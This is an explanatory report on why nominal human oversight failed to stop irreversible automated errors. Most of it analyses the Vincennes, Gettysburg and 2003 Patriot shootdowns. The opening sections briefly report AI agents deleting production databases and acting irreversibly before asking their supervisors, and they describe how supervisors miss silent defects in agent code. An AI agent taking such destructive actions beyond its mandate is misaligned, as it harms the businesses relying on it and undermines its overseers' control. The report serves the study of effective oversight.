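# Cases where nominal human oversight failed to stop irreversible automated errors

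## Human oversight, automated error and the conditions for stopping one

Human oversight is the supervision of an automated system by at least one person, usually someone with the authority to change what the system does. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines it in roughly those terms and takes its main purpose to be reducing risk. Lawmakers rely on it heavily. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires it for every system that the Act classes as high-risk. The rationale is that machines make mistakes and a person supervising them should catch the bad ones.

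In several well-documented cases, harm occurred even though a person was standing by. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which carried a computerised combat system, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing the three men aboard. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, with a safety driver at the wheel. In 2025 and 2026 AI agents (language models that carry out tasks by running commands and calling other software) deleted production databases, which hold the live data that businesses run on.

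An action is irreversible if nobody can undo its effects with the means and time available. The deaths clearly cannot be undone, but whether deleted data can be recovered depends on what copies exist.

### In the loop and on the loop

The usual terms for a supervisor's position come from engineering, where a "control loop" is the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, spent more than 35 years working on Patriot and other air defence systems. His paper *Patriot Wars* (2017) describes control as a continuum from manual operation to full autonomy. Under in-the-loop control, people keep selected key functions and make all or most of the decisions. Under on-the-loop control, which he also calls supervisory control, the system runs every part of the operation automatically while a person sets goals, watches, and intervenes when necessary.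 He uses "full autonomy" to mean that people cannot intervene.

The first two differ in what happens if the supervisor does nothing. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person consents, whereas with a human on the loop, it acts unless a person intervenes. Patriot can run either way. In its semi-automatic mode it will not fire until an operator authorises the shot, and in its automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it.

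The border with full autonomy is harder to draw because official definitions put it somewhere else. The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the directive that governs autonomy in American weapons, calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. This expressly includes weapons that operators can override. A Patriot-like system in automatic mode could therefore count as "autonomous" for the Pentagon and "on the loop" for Hawley, even though both describe the same operation. Hawley's usage suits the study of accidents better because the dispute is over the power to intervene. The official wording may also change, because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, according to *Defining Autonomy* by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

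The hardware also doesn't determine which mode a system is in. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* cites the Altius, an armed drone that can carry out a whole mission by itself. Its maker, Anduril, has marketed it with an operator on the loop. But the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to make the final call on each target, which puts that operator in the loop. People chose that arrangement and could change it without modifying the drone.

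In-the-loop control is safer than on-the-loop control only in the limited sense that an erroneous action cannot proceed until the supervisor approves it. On the loop, the action can run to completion because the supervisor was absent, slow or asleep. But supervisors in the loop do approve erroneous actions when the information in front of them is wrong or when they have stopped reading the requests.

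### Nominal and effective oversight

The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" describe a person's role, but not whether that person could stop an error. Oversight is nominal when an organisation has formally assigned someone to supervise a system, whether or not they could stop an error in practice. It is effective when the supervisor has the information, time, attention and power to stop an error before it does harm. Most effective oversight is also nominal, because someone has been assigned to it, but it is a mistake to assume that nominal oversight is effective.

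Hawley saw that assumption in the Army. American air defence systems must operate under "positive human control", but he writes that nobody has ever clearly defined the requirement. He reports that developers and commanders confidently said it had been met, even where it meant little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". He adds that an automated system with a badly trained crew is, in practice, fully automated. This is the judgement of one insider, though an unusually well-placed one.

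Civilian examples are much the same. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) cites the algorithm that England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used to set school grades in 2020. It gave about 40 per cent of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

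Judging oversight ineffective because harm occurred is circular, so effectiveness has to be defined by conditions that an inspector could have checked the day before the accident. These conditions must be specific to a kind of error, because the same supervisor can be well placed to stop a gradual error but have almost no chance of stopping a sudden one. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree that depends on context.

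### Four conditions for stopping an error

Four conditions cover the cases.

1. The supervisor receives the truth in a usable form.
2. The supervisor has enough time.
3. The supervisor is paying attention.
4. The supervisor has a means of stopping the system that works.

Sterz and colleagues call the first condition "epistemic access". They require the person to know enough to recognise the risk and to pick an action that would reduce it, but not to have complete understanding. Correct data in the system does not meet this condition if it is on a screen that nobody consults or in a format that people under stress misread.

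Of the conditions for stopping an error, supervisors are worst at judging their own attention. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete programming tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent produced correct code, code with a defect that made the automatic checks fail, or code with a defect that passed the checks without any warning. Participants readily spotted the defects that caused a visible failure. They often missed the silent ones while remaining highly confident, and some had run checks too generic to expose the fault. Because these were set exercises and not live systems, the study provides little evidence of how often working engineers miss such defects, but it is a reason to distrust supervisors' own reports that they were vigilant.

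The fourth condition requires more than a stop button. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for options that only seem to give control, and their plainest example is a stop button that malfunctions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for designing oversight, separates whether a person is able to act (with the permission, skill and willingness) from whether any available action would address the risk at that moment. If the damage is already done, even a fully trained operator with every permission has no such action available. In legal scholarship, *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) similarly warns that emergency kill switches and rollbacks might not work on AI agents, particularly when their actions are irreversible.

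Other sources divide the conditions differently. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic failures, lists usable evidence, time, authority and a means of changing the outcome. This splits the fourth condition in two and leaves out attention, a serious omission for jobs that consist of watching a machine that seldom fails. Sterz and colleagues require causal power, epistemic access, self-control and "fitting intentions", meaning that the person wants to reduce the risk. They place attention under self-control and treat time pressure as something that weakens the other conditions. Time should be a separate condition because it is the only one anyone can measure with a stopwatch. Intentions matter less here because none of the supervisors in the four main cases wanted the harm that followed.

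The four conditions are necessary but not sufficient. An informed, attentive person with enough time and a working means of stopping the system can still make the wrong decision.

### The time inequality

The time to intervene is the interval between the first sign of an error that a supervisor could notice and the moment after which nobody can prevent the harm. A supervisor has enough time only if

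time to notice + time to judge + time to act < time to intervene.

The deadline on the right-hand side usually falls before the harm. For example, if a car needs two seconds to stop, the last moment when braking can prevent a collision comes well before the impact.

Nuclear engineers have compared the time available for an action with the time it requires for decades. *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions*, published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in 2007, makes this comparison for actions that plant staff must perform by hand during a fire. The available time runs from the cue for an action to the adverse consequences of not taking it, and the required time consists of diagnosis and implementation. An action is feasible if a crew succeeds in one attempt out of three, but it is reliable only if different crews can repeat it dependably under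 varying conditions. For reliability, the NRC wants extra time to allow for factors such as locked doors, stiff handwheels, smoke and differences between crews.

In a hypothetical example, a computer-controlled pump is filling a chemical tank, and the sensor that should signal the computer to stop has stuck. A second gauge, on the supervisor's screen, still reads correctly. Once that gauge passes the normal mark, the tank will overflow in 120 seconds. The shut-off valve takes 20 seconds to close, which leaves 100 seconds to intervene. The supervisor has other work, so she checks the gauge only every 90 seconds. She needs 25 seconds to decide which instrument to believe and 5 seconds to reach the button.

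She needs 30 seconds if she looks just as the gauge passes the mark, but 120 if she has just looked away, in which case the tank overflows. She succeeds if the wait before her next look is shorter than 70 seconds. The error is equally likely to begin at any point in her 90-second cycle, so her chance of success is 70/90, or about 78 per cent. The table adds two changes to the design: an alarm that gets her attention within 5 seconds, and a pump that fills the tank twice as fast.

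| Set-up | Notice | Judge | Act | Total | Time to intervene | Does she stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pump, no alarm | 0–90 s | 25 s | 5 s | 30–120 s | 100 s | About 78% of the time |
| Original pump, alarm | 5 s | 25 s | 5 s | 35 s | 100 s | Yes, with 65 s to spare |
| Fast pump, no alarm | 0–90 s | 25 s | 5 s | 30–120 s | 40 s | About 11% of the time |
| Fast pump, alarm | 5 s | 25 s | 5 s | 35 s | 40 s | Yes, with 5 s to spare |

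Without an alarm, the faster pump cuts her chances from 78 per cent to 11 per cent, although her job title and the way she works are unchanged. In the NRC's terms, her task is feasible in every row, but it is hard to call it reliable in any except the second, because a margin of five seconds leaves no time for a stiff button or a brief hesitation.

The other three conditions each determine one term of the sum. Attention determines how long she takes to notice, the quality of her information determines how long she takes to judge, and the controls determine how long she takes to act. If one of them fails completely, for example because the button isn't connected to anything, that term becomes infinite and she can't meet any deadline, however long.

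When a supervisor would have too little time to stop an error, one option is to automate the response. According to GlobalSpec's catalogue summary, the American nuclear standard on manual actions sets time requirements that help determine whether an operator may perform a safety action or a machine must. Another option is to make the system wait for the supervisor's approval. A pump that needs consent before filling past the mark gives her as long as she likes. But this works only when the delay itself does no harm, and Hawley notes that the time for engaging a ballistic missile is often too short to seek authorisation from higher command. The system must also ask before it acts. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, observes that if an agent has already committed an irreversible action before asking, the exchange is "notification rather than control".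 Volume adds further strain, because one supervisor needs enough time to catch and stop each error. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that agents already produce intermediate steps faster than their users can meaningfully review them.

### Three types of automated error

Broadly, an automated error is an action or output of an automated system that leads towards a harm the people responsible for the system did not intend. Three different kinds of error fit this definition.

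An automated system's sensor data can be wrong. Hawley writes that before the F/A-18 shootdown, the Patriot system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, and that investigators later traced the false track to electromagnetic interference. A supervisor who sees only the system's own sensor data is unlikely to catch such an error and needs a second, independent source.

The machine may instead have an accurate picture of its situation and still decide wrongly. For example, an AI agent may correctly identify a production database and then delete it. Better sensors would not prevent this. Either the supervisor needs to learn what the agent is about to do in time to refuse it, or the agent needs an enforced limit, which is a restriction built into permissions, software or hardware that the agent cannot choose to override.

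In the third type, the machine is right but the people using it are misled. For example, the computer holds an aircraft's correct altitude, but the crew come away believing something else. Much of the Vincennes case is of this type. Whether the type belongs in this report is a borderline question, because on a strict reading the automation made no error. The Department of Defense's directive supports a wider reading, since it lists "faulty human-machine interaction" among the causes of a weapon system's failure, alongside malfunctions and software errors. Including this type also makes practical sense, because a supervisor who has misread a correct display is no better able to prevent the harm than one whose display is wrong. However, accidents of this type are evidence about displays, training and stress, not about how often machines go wrong, and a more accurate machine would not have prevented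 them.

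## What the supervisor knows: the USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

A supervisor learns the truth only if the system holds the right data, a display shows the data to someone, and that person reports them correctly. The computers aboard USS Vincennes held accurate data about Iran Air Flight 655 from take-off to impact, but the captain fired after his team told him that the climbing airliner was a descending fighter.

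The evidence is good by the standards of military accidents, because the ship's computers recorded the radar tracks and many of the operators' button presses. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's team compared those tapes with the crew's testimony in the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). But the team could not establish what the captain and his closest advisers did at their own consoles, and had no flight recorder from the airliner. Accounts of what people said over the headsets rely largely on memory. Cox, who directed the Navy's history office, points out in *The Fog of War* (2018) that the public version of the report also omitted that the Vincennes had entered Iranian territorial waters in pursuit of gunboats.

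### Seven minutes on 3 July 1988

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that links a long-range radar to computers that can track several hundred aircraft and guide missiles. The crew ran it from consoles in a dark room called the combat information centre. On the morning of 3 July, the ship was exchanging fire with Iranian small boats when Flight 655, an Airbus A300 on a scheduled service to Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas 27 minutes late.

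The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Iran's air force shared the airfield and had recently moved F-14 fighters there, and American commanders had warned of Iranian action around the 4 July weekend. After an Iraqi aircraft attacked the frigate USS Stark in 1987, the Navy had told its captains that they did not have to wait for an enemy to fire first.

The table gives Iranian local time and distances in nautical miles.

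| Time | Distance from ship | Recorded altitude | In the combat information centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 | 900 ft | An operator labels the new track "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 10:20 | 34 | 6,160 ft | A report of an F-14 spreads over the headsets |
| 10:21 | 29 | 7,000 ft | The ship announces that it intends to fire at 20 miles; an officer calls out "possible COMAIR" (commercial aircraft) |
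| 10:22 | 20 | 10,000 ft | The captain holds fire |
| 10:23 | 15 | 11,000 ft | The captain is still receiving correct altitudes |
| 10:24 | 10 | 12,950 ft | The first missile leaves the launcher |
| 10:24 | 8 | 13,500 ft | The missiles hit, killing all 290 people aboard |

General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, reviewed the findings. He put the time between detection and the decision to fire at 7 minutes and 5 seconds. Captain Will Rogers learned of a possible threat about four minutes before that decision and, by Crist's estimate, had less than a minute for the decision itself.

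Rogers spent much of those four minutes on the gun battle. One of the ship's two main guns jammed, and the ship turned hard at 30 knots to keep the other pointed at the boats. Books and loose equipment fell from the desks. Rogers's large display kept showing the boats, so he depended on what others told him about the aircraft.

### How an airliner became a fighter

The misidentification began with IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio query that an aircraft's transponder answers with a code. Throughout the flight, Flight 655's transponder replied with the code 6760 in Mode III, which civil and military aircraft both use. The sailor responsible for identification also saw a reply with the code 1100 in Mode II, a military mode. The Navy associated that code with Iranian F-14s. He announced a possible F-14, and a colleague labelled the track "F-14" on a large display.

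The Mode II reply probably came from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The sailor's IFF indicator picked up replies from a limited area, called a range gate, which an operator had to move by hand to follow a moving target. The sailor selected the airliner's track as it left the airfield and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. During that time the airliner flew towards the ship while the gate stayed near the airfield. Atmospheric conditions that morning carried radio signals unusually far, so a reply from the ground could reach the ship and appear on his indicator as if the airliner had sent it.

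Crist counted one such reply, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, allowed for a possible second. The main Aegis computer never attached a Mode II code to the airliner. Another petty officer, the tactical information coordinator, recalled querying the aircraft again and getting only Mode III. This should have weakened the identification but could not disprove it, because Iranian military aircraft sometimes used Mode III too.

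The crew also missed or misread other signs that the aircraft was an airliner. The flight was on the schedule in the combat information centre, but the sailor responsible for identification missed it when he checked. Cox attributes this partly to the dark room, a difference in time zones and the flight's late departure. The airliner was also inside its assigned 20-mile-wide air corridor. But the display in front of the captain's air-warfare adviser showed the corridor as a single line, and Rogers had noticed that airliners usually kept to the middle. He therefore considered a deviation of three or four miles suspicious.

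The crew also took the pilot's silence as a sign of hostility. The Vincennes broadcast repeated warnings on military and international distress frequencies, and nobody answered. Fogarty's team thought the pilot was probably too busy with air traffic control to monitor the distress channel. The team also found the warnings ambiguous because they did not make clear which aircraft the ship was addressing. The silence was therefore weak evidence of hostility, since an innocent pilot might not have heard the warnings or known they were meant for him.

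Altitude should have been the easiest clue to check. The Vincennes had four large screens for its senior officers, each 42 inches square, which showed an aircraft's position, course and speed but could not show its altitude in real time. An officer had to read the altitude from a small numerical readout on his own console. The readout gave only the current figure, so he had to remember an earlier one to know whether the aircraft was climbing.

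Late in the engagement, the tactical information coordinator reported over the headsets that the aircraft was losing height and gaining speed, but the tapes show no descent before the missiles struck. He feared that the commanders, absorbed in the gun battle, were forgetting about the aircraft, so he repeated himself whenever the circuit was free and was reportedly yelling towards the end.

### The people who could have corrected the picture

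The air-warfare adviser sat beside Rogers and was responsible for turning the operators' reports into a recommendation. He passed on the reports of a descent without looking at the readout in front of him. Crist wrote that a quick look would have revealed the climb. The adviser later testified that the data had meant nothing to him "because I reacted to people", and that he had found these people reliable before.

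The US Department of Defense investigation describes a staffing change that made this failure more likely. Before entering the Gulf, Rogers had moved his best air-warfare officers into the adviser's role. This left a less experienced officer coordinating the air-defence team on 3 July, which in Crist's view removed a second check on the team's reports. The adviser also had to handle the radio link to headquarters for both the air and the surface battle, and Fogarty's team concluded that this reduced his ability to assess the aircraft himself.

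Rogers used a practice called "command by negation", in which subordinates act on their commander's intentions unless he stops them. This puts the commander on the loop, in the terms used earlier, although the subordinates are people rather than machines. Rogers was in the loop for the missiles, because he turned the firing key. But the identification of the aircraft stood unless he objected, and he had little basis for objecting. He said he did not normally use his console readout, because his operators were better trained to read theirs.

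One correct warning reached Rogers. About three minutes before the launch, an officer saw on a readout that the aircraft was slowly climbing. He jumped up and said "possible COMAIR" to Rogers and the adviser, and Rogers raised a hand in acknowledgement. According to the record, the officer did not mention the climb. Rogers therefore had only a possibility to weigh against an apparently firm identification, whereas the altitude would have given him something to check.

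Headquarters could not independently check the identification either. Rear Admiral Anthony Less, who commanded the task force, agreed to the engagement but told the ship to warn the aircraft first. He had no usable live data link, so he relied on the same misidentification that had misled Rogers, and his approval added little protection.

Commander David Carlson, captain of the frigate USS Sides, was 18 miles away and tracking the same aircraft. He judged that it was not a threat because it was on course to pass his ship, was climbing and was emitting no fighter radar. According to Cox, Carlson also had his missile radar pointed at the aircraft, since a military aircraft with a warning receiver would probably react. It did not, which he took as a sign that it was civilian. The Vincennes also pointed its missile radar at the aircraft, and a member of Rogers's team thought that it then veered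 towards another American ship.

Carlson did not transmit his assessment because he assumed that the Aegis radar on the Vincennes gave Rogers a better picture than he had. This was close to automation bias, since he deferred to a machine whose output he had not seen. He was right that the Vincennes had excellent radar data, but he had no way of knowing that its crew had misread them. It is uncertain whether hearing from Carlson too would have changed Rogers's mind, but unlike Less and the adviser, Carlson could have offered an assessment based on a separate ship's radar.

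### Why the crew reported a descent

Fogarty's team could not reconcile the tapes with the testimony, so they asked Navy medical specialists for help. The specialists, who arrived after the hearings had closed, proposed "scenario fulfillment", in which a person convinced of a story unconsciously distorts new evidence until it fits. The coordinator believed an F-14 was attacking, and an attacking aircraft might well dive, so he perceived a dive. He was under heavy stress, and he thought the inexperienced officer coordinating the air-defence team was weak, which encouraged him to take the lead.

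This explains how a trained operator could report the opposite of what his own screen showed. Its weakness is that it would explain almost any misreading that exaggerated the danger, and nobody could test it afterwards.

Rogers gave a more mechanical explanation. *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992), a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, covers it in the most detail. Ships in the area shared radar tracks over a data link, and each track had a four-digit number. Rogers described the following sequence of events.

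1. The Vincennes gave the airliner the number 4474, while the Sides reported the same aircraft as 4131.
2. Aegis recognised that the two tracks were one aircraft and kept 4131. It did this automatically, without alerting the operators.
3. Another ship, USS Spruance, gave the vacant number 4474 to an American A-6 attack aircraft more than 100 miles away. The A-6 was descending.
4. HMS Manchester, a British destroyer, joined the data link and passed the A-6's track to the Vincennes.
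5. As the airliner reached 20 miles, Rogers asked, "What is 4474 doing?" An operator typed in the old number and reported a fast, descending aircraft.

Cox tells this version as fact, and the tapes support part of it. At 10:22 an operator selected track 4474 for five seconds, when that aircraft was 110 miles away at 11,900 feet and flying at 448 knots. Two crew members later recalled the supposed attacker's speed as 445 and 450 knots, but the airliner never exceeded 385. Stress alone does not readily explain why the speeds they recalled were so close to the other aircraft's.

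The rest of the evidence is weaker. Rogers had an obvious interest in blaming the numbering system, and the tapes do not show that the operator who selected 4474 told anyone what he saw. Dotterway also argues from 18 altitudes that the crew remembered. She separates those close to the airliner's true altitude from those far below it, and finds that the first group shows a climbing aircraft and the second a descending one. But sorting the figures by accuracy itself creates much of that pattern. Some of the crew may also have been remembering altitudes from after the missiles hit. Fogarty's team matched one recollection of 7,800 feet to the wreckage, which passed that height 33 seconds after impact.

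Timing could help decide between the explanations. Track 4474 disappeared from the Vincennes's system at about 10:23:45, 40 seconds after the operator selected it. Crowe placed the first report of a descent just after that, too late for anyone to still be reading the A-6's altitude. However, one operator remembered noticing and reporting a descent while the aircraft was between 25 and 20 miles away, during 10:22, when 4474 was still available. The confusion over numbers could therefore have started the belief that the aircraft was descending, but it is unlikely to have produced all the later reports.

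Fogarty's finding that no "track crossover" occurred rules out two aircraft sharing the number 4131, but it does not rule out Rogers's account, which depends on the reuse of 4474. Investigators also suggested that the coordinator had called out only distances, or had confused distance with altitude on his readout. Listeners could easily have mistaken a count of "eleven, ten, nine" miles for thousands of feet.

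These explanations can all be partly true, but they call for different remedies. If stress was the main cause, the Navy needed to select and train its crews differently. If the old track number misled the crew, Aegis needed to alert operators whenever it renumbered an aircraft. In either case, the adviser could have exposed the error by reading the altitude for the selected track on his own console.

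### Whether the false report changed the decision

Crist and Crowe read the same findings but disagreed about how much the reported descent mattered. Crist thought the adviser's last report, of an aircraft descending rapidly towards the ship, "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought it unlikely to have settled the issue. He argued that an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles could still attack, and Rogers had testified that altitude was only one of many pieces of information. Crowe estimated that only 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first report of a descent and the decision to fire.

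Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci sided with Crowe. He told reporters that the errors were "not crucial", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*. He said that without the F-14 label, the aircraft would still have counted as unidentified and assumed hostile.

Crowe's argument is stronger as a defence of what a reasonable captain might do than as an explanation of why Rogers fired. At 20 miles, Rogers already had the F-14 identification, the unanswered warnings and his adviser's request to fire, but he waited because the aircraft was emitting no fighter radar. By ten miles, he also had reports that the aircraft was descending, which appeared to confirm an attack. But the aircraft was also much closer, which left less time to defend the ship. Because both changed together, the record cannot show which led him to fire.

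Two of the investigation's opinions favour Crist. Fogarty's team called altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft has no hostile intent. They also wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied solely on the data in his combat system. The evidence doesn't support a firmer conclusion, since a climbing aircraft that flew straight at the ship and ignored its warnings would still have worried Rogers.

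The crew could not establish for certain what the aircraft was in four minutes, because no friendly aircraft was close enough to look at it. There was time to read its altitude twice, however, and the main obstacle to doing so was that nobody in the chain between the coordinator and Rogers realised that the reports needed checking.

### Was this an automated error?

Crowe said that the sensor data were accurate and Aegis had performed as designed. Nobody had ever advertised the system as able to identify a type of aircraft, he said, and that remained a matter for human judgement.

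Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, a study of how software contributes to military accidents, rejects this test as too narrow because software can meet its specification and still lead its users to make mistakes. Ding traces such failures to the way armed forces buy software. Contractors often write it with little input from its users, who first try it at the end of development, when the basic design is hard to change. Ding does not deny that the crew made mistakes, but argues that earlier choices had made those mistakes likely.

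A fair test for a software failure, and one that doesn't count every misuse of a computer, is whether an ordinary action by a competent operator could produce a misleading result without warning. The range gate was a design fault by this test, because leaving a track selected could place another aircraft's code beside it. If Rogers's account is right, the computer also changed the track number by itself and without warning, which was an even clearer fault. The adviser's failure to look down at his console does not meet the test, because the console showed the correct altitude.

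The investigators accepted some of this in practice. Although they praised Aegis, they recommended that the Navy make the range gate follow the selected aircraft and consider showing altitude on the large screens. Crowe went further and asked for a way to display "ascending" or "descending". He and Carlucci had visited a mock-up of the system, and he thought a captain should not have to look back and forth between displays for vital data.

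Automating the decision to fire would not necessarily have made the ship safer. Aegis had accurate data on the aircraft's position and movement, but not on its identity. Following its procedures, the crew had treated the aircraft as an assumed enemy since it left the coast. An automatic rule to fire on any such aircraft that kept approaching and ignored warnings could have killed the same people. A better way of getting the data to Rogers would have helped.

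### The USS Gettysburg, December 2024

Thirty-six years later, another American cruiser with Aegis shot down an aircraft that its crew had misidentified. The USS Gettysburg carried a later version of Aegis than the Vincennes (American Homefront Project, 2025). In the early hours of 22 December 2024, local time, the Gettysburg fired at two US Navy F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. One missile destroyed a jet after both crew members had ejected. The other passed one or two plane-lengths behind the second jet.

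The Navy released its investigation on 4 December 2025. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), blames too little joint training, poor cohesion in the strike group and a lack of "forceful backup" (people willing to challenge a decision) on the cruiser. The released report is heavily redacted, so outsiders cannot reconstruct what each operator saw as closely as they can for the Vincennes.

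The night had begun with American strikes on the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen. The Houthis replied with drones and anti-ship missiles sooner than the Gettysburg's crew expected. Air Force Times reported that the crew later believed all friendly aircraft had landed, and that the two jets appeared on their screens as "unknown". The crew mistook the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles.

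They had very little time. *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026), an analysis by an Indian Air Force officer, puts the detection of the two tracks at 23:23 GMT, the first launch at 23:24, and the second about 40 seconds later. Air Force Times puts the launches about a minute later. On either timeline, the captain had less warning than Rogers did.

IFF should have marked the jets as friendly, but the ship's equipment had been failing for days. Shukla counts an average of eleven IFF faults a day in the preceding week and five more in the last five hours. The crew fixed them with resets and did not report them to their superiors. The sailors on watch did not know IFF was not working, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had also been dropping out. The investigators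 described an "expectation and false belief" that both systems were working.

Other sources of information were weak at the same time. The Gettysburg had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and the radar on the strike group's early-warning aircraft had a fault. The watch in the combat information centre was also changing (The Aviationist, *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment*, 2025). The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group and had taken no part in planning the strikes. Its team did not properly understand when or by what route aircraft would return.

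The failure therefore began earlier in the flow of information than it had in 1988. The Vincennes's computers had correct data on the airliner, but the crew did not relay it accurately to the captain. On the Gettysburg, the system lacked some of the information that could have identified the jets, and showing altitude on a large screen would not have fixed that. The captain needed to know that his instruments were unreliable, because the lack of a friendly reply means little when the equipment that should receive it is broken. Rogers had faced a similar problem when the airliner did not answer radio warnings.

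The people around the captain again failed to correct him. Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, but Air Force Times reports that the strike group's battle watch captain gave no order to stop or hold fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. The strike group, like Rogers, used command by negation, but the missiles left much less than five minutes for anyone to object.

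The official verdict was harsher than in 1988. Fogarty had found that Rogers acted prudently, but the new investigators called the Gettysburg captain's decision wrong given the information available to him. The Navy had by then removed him from command. The investigators also found that people at several levels could have prevented the shootdown. According to TWZ, officials said that the IFF fault affected other ships too, and that the Navy had since spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis and begun 15 training initiatives.

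Shukla also thinks command by negation suits only situations in which commanders have a clear picture and all their systems work. With IFF and the data links failing, the strike group should have imposed tighter control over firing. But the Gettysburg had not reported these faults, so the group's commanders left the cruiser as free to fire as a ship whose equipment worked.

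## Consent and veto: the Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Tighter control over firing, the kind Shukla wanted for the Gettysburg, can mean that a shot needs a supervisor's consent. Under looser control, the shot goes ahead unless the supervisor vetoes it. Patriot crews could use either arrangement in 2003, when they shot down the Tornado and the F/A-18.

### An automatic mode from a nuclear war system

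A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control van with two soldiers inside. One identifies targets and decides whether to engage them, while the other helps and fires the missiles. A battalion command centre directs several batteries. Patriot's software sorts the objects on the radar into types, such as aircraft, ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals.

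*Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a set of slides for an MIT course, calls Patriot's semi-automatic mode "management by consent" and its automatic mode "management by exception". In both modes an operator can also abort the interceptor in flight.

Hawley asked an engineer at Patriot's main contractor where the logic of the automatic mode came from. The engineer said it came from Safeguard, the first operational American system for shooting down ballistic missiles, deployed briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard was designed to intercept the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Once someone had approved the start of an engagement, its computers ran most of the battle. Hawley considers that reasonable for Safeguard, because the stakes justified large risks and little at that altitude could be mistaken for a warhead.

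Patriot works much lower, in crowded and ambiguous airspace, where the same logic has many more chances to mistake one object for another. Its automatic mode is also close to all-or-nothing, with few points where operators can influence an engagement without taking over completely.

When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it issued guidance telling units not to use automatic mode. But in the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched it on to engage Iraqi Scud missiles, because semi-automatic mode gave too little support for such fast engagements. Crews had close calls with friendly aircraft, according to anecdotal reports, but shot none down, and the Army came out of the war trusting automatic mode. In a 1992 working paper, Hawley argued unsuccessfully against relying on it.

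### The Tornado, 22 March 2003

The RAF Tornado was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF Board of Inquiry's findings, gives the time of the shootdown as 23:48 on 22 March. That was 02:48 on 23 March in Kuwait, so both dates appear in print.

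A Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming at them. They sent an IFF query, got no reply, and fired. The target was a Tornado aircraft beginning its descent, and the interceptor killed the pilot and navigator.

According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, the Patriot batteries were assigned to stop ballistic missiles and could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, but they had no air defence role. Mislabelling the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile therefore made it a target that the battery could attack on its own authority.

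The Board of Inquiry traced the label to the software's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles. These criteria covered the many types available worldwide and were broad enough to fit a jet descending towards its base. The Board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

A working IFF reply would have prevented the shot. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure, that triggered no cockpit warning. Ground crew had successfully tested its encrypted mode, Mode 4, before the engines started, but the Board found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the flight. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, which the battery had not loaded. The Board counted this as a contributory factor, although Mode 1 would not have helped if the Tornado's whole IFF set had lost power.

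The crew had few other ways to check. Their communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so they reached the battalion through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The Board thought a wider view of the air traffic would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose IFF was not working.

Accounts differ on how long the crew had to decide. The Board gives about one minute, but Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than ten seconds. They may be measuring from different moments. If the Board is right, the crew had time to prevent the shootdown without identifying the object. The Board found that if the crew had held their fire, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But they had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and waiting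 could have killed them if the object had been a missile.

It is also unclear which mode the battery was in. The Board says the crew decided to fire and then launched a missile, which sounds like consent. Bertuccelli's slides note a belief that both shootdowns happened in automatic mode. If the Board's description is literally true, in-the-loop control failed in the Tornado shootdown, because the crew approved a shot that their rules allowed and the information on their screen supported.

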